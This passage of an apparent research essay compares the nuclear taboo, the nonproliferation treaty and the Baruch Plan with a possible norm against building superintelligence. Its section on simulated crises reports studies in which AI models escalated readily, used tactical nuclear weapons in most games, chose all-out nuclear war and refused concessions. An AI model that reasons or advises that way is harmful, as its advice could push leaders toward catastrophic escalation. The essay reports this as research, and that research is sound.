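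Allison and colleagues think the word "nuclear" works as a mental shortcut that brings moral judgements with it, which agrees with Tannenwald's account of how stigma starts. They argue that fear of retaliation does not explain the result, since about 87% of respondents expected China to counterattack even after a conventional strike. I would not put much weight on that argument alone, because they asked how likely a counterattack was but not how bad it would be.

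Several differences between the two designs may explain the gap between the results. China and Russia, unlike Iran, can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Respondents in the later study had several alternatives, whereas those in the Iran experiment had only one, in which many Americans would die. And no American soldiers' lives depended on the factory strike. The aversion to using nuclear weapons seems to be real and strong enough to outweigh a moderate military advantage, but many people set it aside when the alternative is a large number of deaths among their own compatriots.

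Survey answers also depend on what respondents are told. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022) summarises an experiment by Koch and Wells in which vivid descriptions of a nuclear attack's effects lowered support for one, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reports that Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and concluded that norms against targeting civilians do constrain American opinion.

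Outside the United States the evidence is just as mixed. Follow-up surveys found that the British, French and Israeli publics, like the American one, would support nuclear use when it was more effective. But Russians surveyed by Smetana and Onderco would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. Such an explosion would kill no civilians, so they must have objected to something else.

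### From public opinion to decisions

Tannenwald's claim was mainly about leaders, who, unlike survey respondents, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The best experimental evidence on people like them comes from Cold War wargames in which officials and experts acted out crises. Pauly studied the records of these games and found that players worried about retaliation and about getting a reputation as warmongers.

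Public opinion can still influence decision-makers. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which British members of parliament changed their views after seeing polling data and military officers became warier of recommending force when the public opposed it. Leaders can also influence the public. Koch and Wells found respondents more willing to support a nuclear attack when the president made the decision. American planners expected something similar during the Cold War. A document quoted by Schwartz (2024) predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while a larger share of people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. If that is right, allies may restrain a president more than voters do. In 1950, for example, Attlee tried to restrain Truman.

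Critics also object that a norm constrains people largely through the reactions they expect from others, and someone answering a hypothetical question online expects no protests from allies or refusals from generals. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen go further and argue that such experiments prime Americans to accept war crimes. This is a serious objection to reading the Iran result as a forecast. But real social pressure would not necessarily favour restraint. In a war with heavy casualties, it could just as easily favour using the bomb, as it did in 1945.

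Sagan and Valentino have since tried to supply some of the missing arguments. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, describes their 2025 experiment, which showed respondents arguments for and against nuclear use side by side. Most messages had little effect once people had read the counterargument. But the warning that American use would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies still lowered support. Legal and moral arguments did much less.

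Campaigners against superintelligence would find it hard to use that warning. It persuades people because using nuclear weapons would break a record of non-use. Companies already say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, so a government that joined them would not be setting a precedent.

### Several reasons for restraint

Most of these experiments contrast a rational explanation for not using nuclear weapons, the fear of retaliation, with a moral one. Goddard and Larkin argue that this contrast hides at least five mechanisms, which can lead to opposite predictions.

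Rational explanations for nuclear restraint emphasize either cost or credibility. In the first, nuclear weapons deter simply because the damage would be unbearable. In the second, a threat deters only when the other side believes it. Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation" promised enormous damage, but critics doubted that any president would carry it out, since doing so would invite the destruction of the United States. Among moral explanations, a taboo forbids any use of nuclear weapons, while the norm of civilian immunity forbids killing civilians by any means.

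The fifth mechanism is contestation, meaning argument over which norm applies and what it requires. Leaders and publics hold many norms at once, including a duty of self-defence, so people who want to use a weapon can appeal to one norm against another. In Goddard and Larkin's example, the norm against assassination weakened after drones could hit individuals accurately and officials defended "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared civilians.

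The distinctions matter because newer nuclear weapons could kill far fewer people. The American Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The B61-12 bomb can be set to a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons.

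| Mechanism | What restrains leaders | Likely effect of small, accurate warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Unbearable damage | Use becomes more likely, because the damage looks bearable |
| Credibility | Belief that the other side will respond | Use becomes less likely, because a limited response is easier to believe |
| Taboo | Abhorrence of any nuclear weapon | Little change |
| Civilian immunity | The number of civilians killed | Use becomes more likely where few civilians live |
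| Contestation | Who wins the argument over norms | Depends on how people justify or condemn the weapons |

In an essay in Tannenwald and Acton's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, Tannenwald points out that making a nuclear weapon more ethical also makes it more usable. Robert McNamara seems to have understood this in 1965, when he argued against acquiring low-yield weapons merely to break down the distinction between nuclear and conventional war.

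A norm against superintelligence would face the same kind of argument. A laboratory that claims to have a safer method, or a government that says it must build superintelligence before a hostile rival does, could agree that uncontrolled superintelligence would be terrible and still persuade people that its own project is an exception.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether the taboo appears in the behaviour of AI models. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.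 The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents then escalated. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions.

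GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline, and in every game where a deadline meant it would lose.

In their written reasoning, the models treated nuclear weapons mostly as tools. Claude described limited nuclear use as a way to show that it would not accept conventional defeat passively. GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets and avoid cities. In Goddard and Larkin's terms, this looks like respect for civilian immunity without the nuclear taboo. Gemini threatened to destroy the other side's population centres. All three models identified the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold, but this did little to stop them from crossing it.

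The game's rules partly explain this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won. Players faced no voters, allies or protesters, and the winner suffered no lasting damage to its reputation. Humans playing by those rules might also have used nuclear weapons, and Payne had no human players for comparison. But Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The rules therefore probably don't fully explain the result, though newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

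Payne suggests that the taboo may depend partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, which models can describe without feeling. Another possibility is that the models' training text includes a great deal of Cold War strategy that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The games cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they do not measure the taboo among people because only models played.

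Payne also worries, for reasons that don't depend on the simulation, that the taboo may look stronger than it is. Historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use, and perhaps none of them pushed leaders hard enough to break it. No one proposes letting language models decide whether to launch, as Payne notes, but defence ministries are exploring them as advisers. A model that uses the language of the taboo without being inhibited by it could change the advice leaders hear in a crisis.

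### Threats and treaties in 2025 and 2026

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has repeatedly used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Kyiv. In November 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which its doctrine allows nuclear use. These threats depend on people seeing nuclear weapons as uniquely terrible, so they are some evidence that the taboo exists. But they also make nuclear use a routine subject of diplomacy, which supports Paul's objection to the word "taboo".

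Agreements on nuclear weapons are in worse condition. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025), Goddard called it "a nasty time for the nuclear order" and thought it unlikely that the United States and Russia would renew New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. Tannenwald's essay explains why such treaties matter to the taboo even though they don't address first use. By signing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, both superpowers left themselves open to retaliation and so accepted that their weapons were for deterrence. When treaties lapse, governments lose a regular occasion for confirming that understanding.

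The norm against nuclear explosive tests came under pressure too. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary soon explained that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, the need to explain is a sign that the norm still has some force.

The record of non-use has held. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, despite years of fighting and heavy losses, and the United States used none in its 2026 war with Iran. We can't infer from either case what a leader would do when facing the choice in Sagan and Valentino's scenario. The United States, Russia and China are all investing in smaller and more precise nuclear weapons. Judging by the surveys, leaders would find it easiest to win public support for using weapons of this kind.

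## The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons

The nonproliferation norm is a closer precedent than the nuclear taboo for a norm against bids for superintelligence, which would have to forbid building superintelligence in the first place. A treaty and inspectors support the nonproliferation norm, and dozens of countries that could have built a bomb have not done so. It is much less clear how many of them held back because of the norm.

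### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of what it has done since.

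The non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise more than the nuclear-weapon states do. They agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. They also accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the IAEA, on all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory or under their control. The inspectors check only that nobody diverts this material to weapons, and they must avoid hampering the country's economic or technological development.

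In exchange, the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members that have the technology to share it. Suppliers may sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to non-nuclear countries only under safeguards, so a government that wants to buy a reactor has a reason to accept inspections. Each member also gets some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb, which probably mattered more to many governments than the reactors did.

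Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear powers promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, not to help other states make them, and to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty sets them no deadline and does not oblige them to admit inspectors. Other members have long complained about this inequality.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that a nuclear nonproliferation treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. They doubt that governments will reach a comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see a benefit in joint restraint.

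The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now has 191 parties. In May 2026, their five-yearly review ended without an agreed statement for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Members nevertheless continued to voice support for the treaty itself.

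### Why so few countries built the bomb

President Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that the world might have 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts nine today (SIPRI, 2026).

Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for judging the norm's effect. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and said the bomb would spread "unless we are successful". He got a partial ban that August. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found most of them too pessimistic. American intelligence analysts tended to look at which countries could build a bomb and paid less attention to whether they wanted one. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts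 and officials shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that narrowed the changes they could imagine. If few governments ever wanted the bomb badly, there is less restraint for the norm to explain.

Technical difficulty explains why a few governments that wanted nuclear weapons failed to get them. Libya, for example, bought centrifuges for enriching uranium on the black market and never had a working enrichment plant. But difficulty cannot explain why Japan, Germany and Sweden have none. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that forty or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons.

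American protection explains more. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* lists treaties, sanctions and security commitments to allies among the main barriers the United States has built against proliferation. Some of this protection came with threats. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and South Korea could hardly refuse while it relied on American troops for its defense. Its restraint owed little to any norm. American protection does not explain every case, however, since Britain and France built bombs despite having it, and Egypt built none despite facing a nuclear-armed Israel without it.

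In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), the political scientist Etel Solingen compares East Asia with the Middle East and argues that whether a country seeks nuclear weapons depends mostly on how its leaders stay in power. Leaders whose supporters depend on exports and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would drive away trading partners. Leaders who rule through closed economies and state industries have less to lose. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fit the first pattern, and Iraq, Libya and North Korea fit the second. But trading partners punish a nuclear programme only if they object to it, so the norm already contributes to the losses that Solingen describes.

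Rublee (2009), in *Nonproliferation Norms*, argues that social pressure is central to nuclear restraint, using Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany as cases. She distinguishes three ways in which this pressure works. Persuasion changes what a government wants. Social conformity makes it embarrassing or damaging for a government to act on what it still wants. Identification leads a government to follow the example of a country that matters to it. The type of pressure affects how long restraint lasts, since a government that merely conforms may build a bomb once others stop objecting. Rublee warns that if the system of social pressure decays, states that have held back may reconsider.

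Sweden comes closest to being a case of a country persuaded not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1954 its supreme commander publicly asked for them, when Swedish scientists were already studying how to make them, and polls in the late 1950s found that more Swedes supported a bomb than opposed it. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation was prominent among the opponents. The government kept postponing the decision while public opinion turned against the bomb. Cost also mattered, because the armed forces came to see that a bomb would take money from the rest of their budget. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

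Norms can also encourage countries to acquire nuclear weapons. When France tested its first bomb in February 1960, President de Gaulle responded, "Hurrah for France!" The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* names prestige as a motive for Iraq, India and Pakistan, and as part of the reason Britain and France kept most of their arsenals after the Cold War. The nonproliferation norm had to make having nuclear weapons embarrassing rather than prestigious, and it never did so for the five recognised nuclear powers.

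Nobody can say what percentage of nuclear restraint is due to the norm, because so much of its effect works through the other causes. Sanctions need a rule to enforce, and a government pressing an ally to stop enriching uranium can point to a treaty the ally has signed. Most plausibly, alliances, trade and technical problems stopped the governments that most wanted the bomb, while the norm kept many others from seriously considering it.

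### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government started the programme in the 1970s, when it faced Cuban troops in Angola and was isolated because of apartheid. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, Western governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the test. That November the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo and told states not to help the country make nuclear weapons. International pressure had stopped the test, which satellites could see, but work on the bombs continued in secret, and by 1989 South Africa had six.

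F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered engineers to dismantle the bombs. South Africa joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the programme only in March 1993. He said the deterrent was no longer needed because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War had ended, and that it hindered the country's foreign relations. Some observers suspect that the government also did not want to leave a nuclear arsenal to Nelson Mandela's African National Congress. South Africa's security motive had mostly gone by 1989, and *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) argues that a state builds the bomb only when three conditions hold together, with security and prestige among the motives, and that at least one was missing in South Africa and Egypt.

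Stigma played a smaller, indirect part. Other countries shunned South Africa over apartheid and could not condemn bombs they had not seen. But the treaty gave de Klerk a recognised way to show that the country had changed. He could sign it, open the sites and let inspectors check the uranium against the production records. In Rublee's terms, this looks like social conformity. An AI company that renounced superintelligence would find it harder to earn the same credit, because it could not easily prove that it had kept no copy of a deleted model.

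### North Korea keeps its bombs

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when it wanted Soviet power reactors. IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, and their samples suggested that the country had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

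A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

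Other governments condemned North Korea's nuclear test almost unanimously. The Security Council, including China and Russia, imposed sanctions that by 2017 banned North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood. None of this changed the country's nuclear policy. The regime runs a closed economy of the kind Solingen describes, and its leaders did not need foreign approval to stay in power. They also feared an American attack. Their officials cited Libya, whose ruler gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support. Condemnation has little effect on a government that is already isolated and thinks it needs nuclear weapons to survive.

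The norm survived North Korea's breach. Polls have long found that most South Koreans want a bomb, but neither South Korea nor Japan has built one, and American protection is probably much of the reason. Condemnation of North Korea has weakened, though. According to the United Nations, references to the country were dropped from the draft statement at the 2026 review conference, and South Korea's delegate regretted that members could not send even a simple message about it.

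### What AI would need

Maas (2019) argues in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* that building a norm into institutions can counter or slow the spread of a weapon, and that this lesson from nuclear history is useful for military AI despite key differences between the two technologies. For superintelligence, the institutions would need an observable step between permitted and forbidden work, a scarce input to monitor, and a benefit for those who abstain.

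There is no sharp technical line between enriching uranium for reactors and enriching it for weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5%, and weapons material around 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and a country that has made reactor fuel has already done well over half the work of reaching weapons grade. Inspectors therefore measure how much material a country has. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and these figures change little because they depend on physics.

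The training limits that Scher and colleagues propose are also numerical, but no physical law determines how much computation makes a model dangerous. As programmers find better algorithms, the same computation produces a more capable model, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Each revision would reopen the argument about which work to permit.

For the scarce input, most proposals look to advanced chips.

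| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source of scarcity | Ore is common, but few countries can enrich uranium or extract plutonium | A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML |
| Amount needed | Kilograms for one bomb | Many thousands of chips for a leading model, and fewer as algorithms improve |
| Evidence of misuse | Dust from a facility shows how far its operators enriched uranium | A chip looks the same whatever it has computed |
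| Legitimate users | Mainly power stations and research reactors | Companies in almost every industry |

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article in AI Frontiers, think the comparison fails. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In their view, chips do not qualify because smugglers already move them to China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and more efficient software can make up for weaker hardware. Trained models are also software, and companies have a commercial interest in spreading them widely.

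Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has uses across the economy, whereas the most important use of splitting the atom has been the bomb. They add that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rather govern AI through standards and existing regulators, and their models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

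Advocates of compute governance, or control over access to computing power, had already argued the opposite. Girish Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that computing power is easier to control than AI's other main ingredients, data and algorithms. Training a leading model takes so many advanced chips that officials can detect, count and withhold them, and very few companies make them.

Nuclear history supports the advocates' case more than Horowitz and Kahn allow. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which they say depend on concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore is widespread. The hard part is enriching it, and knowledge of how to do that leaked. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, the controls delayed proliferation by decades.

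Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain time, and they are probably right that controls cannot keep ordinary AI from spreading. The delay might still be useful against bids for superintelligence if governments used it to agree on a rule. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage. If it did, AI would start to resemble nuclear weapons in the respect where they find the comparison weakest.

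Chip controls alone would not create a norm against seeking superintelligence. Tannenwald, in her essay in Tannenwald and Acton, argues that force and physical denial cannot sustain a prohibition for long, because participants must believe that what is forbidden is illegitimate and abhorrent. A US refusal to sell chips to a Chinese company would not by itself persuade the company that seeking superintelligence is either.

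Countries that forgo superintelligence would also be harder to reward. The Nonproliferation Treaty could offer civilian nuclear power because a reactor is different from a bomb. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, copies this bargain. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits broadly and withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out. But the most useful civilian AI differs from the forbidden kind only in how capable it is. A stricter limit on training would therefore leave members with fewer benefits to share and increase what a country could gain by secretly exceeding it.

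A norm against superintelligence would also have to restrain the countries closest to building it. Most states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a weapon they did not have, and both superpowers wanted them to. American companies are now among those closest to superintelligence. They already have the chips, and their government controls much of the supply. Withholding chips can keep newcomers out of the race, but it does not stop the leaders, who would have to give up an advantage that is nearly within reach. The treaty's article on disarmament is the only one that calls for a comparable sacrifice from the strongest states, and in more than fifty years it has not led any of the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm.

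## Unequal rules: the Baruch Plan, India's bomb and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have renounced nuclear weapons, while five others keep them. Governments were already arguing over that kind of inequality in 1946, before any rule against the bomb existed. A norm against bids for superintelligence would face the same dispute if the United States, which could do the most to enforce it, exempted its own companies.

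### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would control uranium and thorium, license and inspect harmless uses, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives.

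This dealt with the problem that the same plant can make reactor fuel and bomb material. If only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, anyone else's would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

Baruch thought nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb. He wanted governments to set penalties in advance and no country to be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after this system was working.

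Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament before inspection. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, give up control of its uranium and stop its weapons research while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Even if the Americans had kept every promise, they would still have known how to build a bomb.

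The voting rules made things worse. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to Moscow, points out that the authority would have decided by majority and that the United States had the majority. The commission's vote that December supports this, since ten members backed the report containing Baruch's proposals and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

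A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway notes that in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The papers show Soviet leaders trying to make their refusal look better. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that they seemed to oppose all verification, and within weeks they had added international inspection within the Security Council system to their proposal. Meanwhile Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, denounced the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. The plan's unfairness made it much easier for Stalin to defend a refusal he wanted anyway.

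Aschenbrenner's plan for superintelligence follows the same order as Baruch's, with the American lead first and international control afterwards. China would have as much reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had, or more, since Baruch at least offered to give up the weapon.

### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India campaigned against nuclear weapons long before it had any. In 1954 its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear testing, and in 1965 India asked for a nonproliferation treaty that would treat all countries alike. But China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The 1968 treaty recognised China as a nuclear power and would have admitted India only as a country without nuclear weapons, and India refused to sign it.

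In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the rules on nuclear exports. India did not test again until May 1998, when it carried out five tests in three days.

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He asks why Indian weapons should be dangerous if the weapons of the five recognised powers make those powers safer, and why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He also objects that many countries without bombs are protected by another country's. By his count, only Africa and southern Asia lay outside any such arrangement. He calls these double standards "a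 sort of international nuclear apartheid". In his view, the inequality became permanent when members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, which left India no reason to wait.

Singh's argument can be used to conclude either that everyone should disarm or that India should have the bomb too. Singh says India would have preferred universal disarmament, but his article also has a section headed "Join the Club".

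Critics in the region doubted that India's tests had much to do with principle. Himal's *India doomsday clock* argues that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, thanks to better relations with China and other neighbours, and that the tests contradicted its own doctrine, which called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the decision to a new consensus among Indian leaders that they needed nuclear weapons for security, and to a public desire for international recognition. Singh denies that the government was chasing votes, arguing that one simple low-yield device would have been enough for that. The tests made India equal to the five recognised powers in one respect, but Pakistan, its main rival, matched it by testing its own bombs before the end of the month.

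The Security Council condemned India's and Pakistan's tests, and the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them by the end of 2001. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's first test, in 1974. In September 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian ones and keep to its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and still did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan wanted similar terms but did not get them.

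India's bomb led to three decades of restricted nuclear trade, which may have discouraged other countries. But the exemption also showed them that a large country with powerful friends can outlast disapproval, and it made the rule depend on who the violator was. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises research by Das, who found that official talk about nuclear cooperation between India and the United States after 2001 presented India both as a rational partner and as a potentially irresponsible non-Western country.

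### Stigmatising the weapons for everyone

Other countries without the bomb wanted to remove the exemption rather than share in it. From 2013, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people. The campaign became known as the Humanitarian Initiative, and Brown (2026), in *Preparing for the First Review Conference*, describes it as an effort to make nuclear weapons a humanitarian issue instead of a matter of security and deterrence. It led to a pledge to "fill the legal gap", because, as the German political foundation FES points out, nuclear weapons were the only weapons of mass destruction that international law had not banned. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021.

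Members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons (TPNW) promise never "under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use them (NPT Briefing Book, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). No country is exempt. The First Meeting of States Parties to the TPNW's *Draft Vienna Declaration of the 1st Meeting of States Parties* (2022) openly gives the members' aim as "further stigmatizing and de-legitimizing nuclear weapons". It also calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty the cornerstone of the whole system, so these governments were not rejecting the older treaty, despite its unequal rules.

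By November 2026 the ban treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are just over half of the world's countries, and support is especially strong in Africa and the Americas. Every nuclear-armed state boycotted the negotiations, as did most members of NATO, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Even Norway, which had hosted the first conference, stayed out because it relies on American nuclear protection. India also stayed away, although the treaty set the same terms for every country, as India had long demanded. Indian officials said that the treaty had no means of verification and that talks belonged in the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, where the nuclear powers take part. That is a serious objection, but by then India also had its own nuclear weapons to lose.

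The nuclear ban treaty's 75 members, about 38% of all states, already exceed Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold for a cascade, but no cascade has followed. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counted 99 members and signatories at the end of 2025, and that total grew by two in the next eleven months. The mine ban spread much faster, probably because countries that owned mines joined it, whereas the nuclear ban treaty has so far attracted only countries without nuclear weapons.

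The treaty has not slowed the arms build-up either. The nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 usable warheads at the start of 2026, 473 more than in 2017. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against what members called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". Members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They reached consensus on all this in the year the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review failed, but they did not need the consent of any nuclear power.

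The treaty may have had more effect on what governments are willing to say. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". That November G20 leaders, including those of the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible. Russia's threats over Ukraine explain the G20 statement at least as well as the treaty does, though the treaty's members had already used similar language.

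### Is an unequal norm worth having?

In 1999 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined the usual arguments against letting poorer countries have nuclear weapons. Inkstick's *Oriental is for rugs not for foreign policy* summarises his view that these arguments depend on seeing "us" as responsible and trustworthy and "them" as unstable. Gusterson replied that the nuclear powers had their own history of accidents, reckless threats and wasteful spending, so the same arguments counted against them too.

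Shampa Biswas, a political scientist who favours abolishing nuclear weapons, goes further in *Nuclear Desire* (2014). According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Biswas argues that campaigns against the spread of the bomb draw attention away from the powerful states that benefit from the existing order, while the harm from producing nuclear power and weapons falls on some of the world's most vulnerable people. In an account reviewed by the Arms Control Association, the historian Jonathan Hunt argues that the recognised nuclear powers used the aim of "saving humanity from itself" to justify intervening in other countries' affairs. Campaigners against superintelligence also speak on behalf of humanity, and governments that remember this history may be sceptical of them.

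The best reply is that a country without nuclear weapons is usually better off if its neighbours have none either. Graham and Shaw (1998) report that the belief that more nuclear-armed states would harm international security helped bring about the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Graham led the American effort to secure that extension, so he is not a neutral source. But more than 180 non-nuclear countries have stayed in the treaty while complaining about it, and only North Korea has left. This suggests that they find the rule useful as well as unfair. South Asia after 1998 also supports the reply, because India's neighbours did not become safer when India escaped from the inequality.

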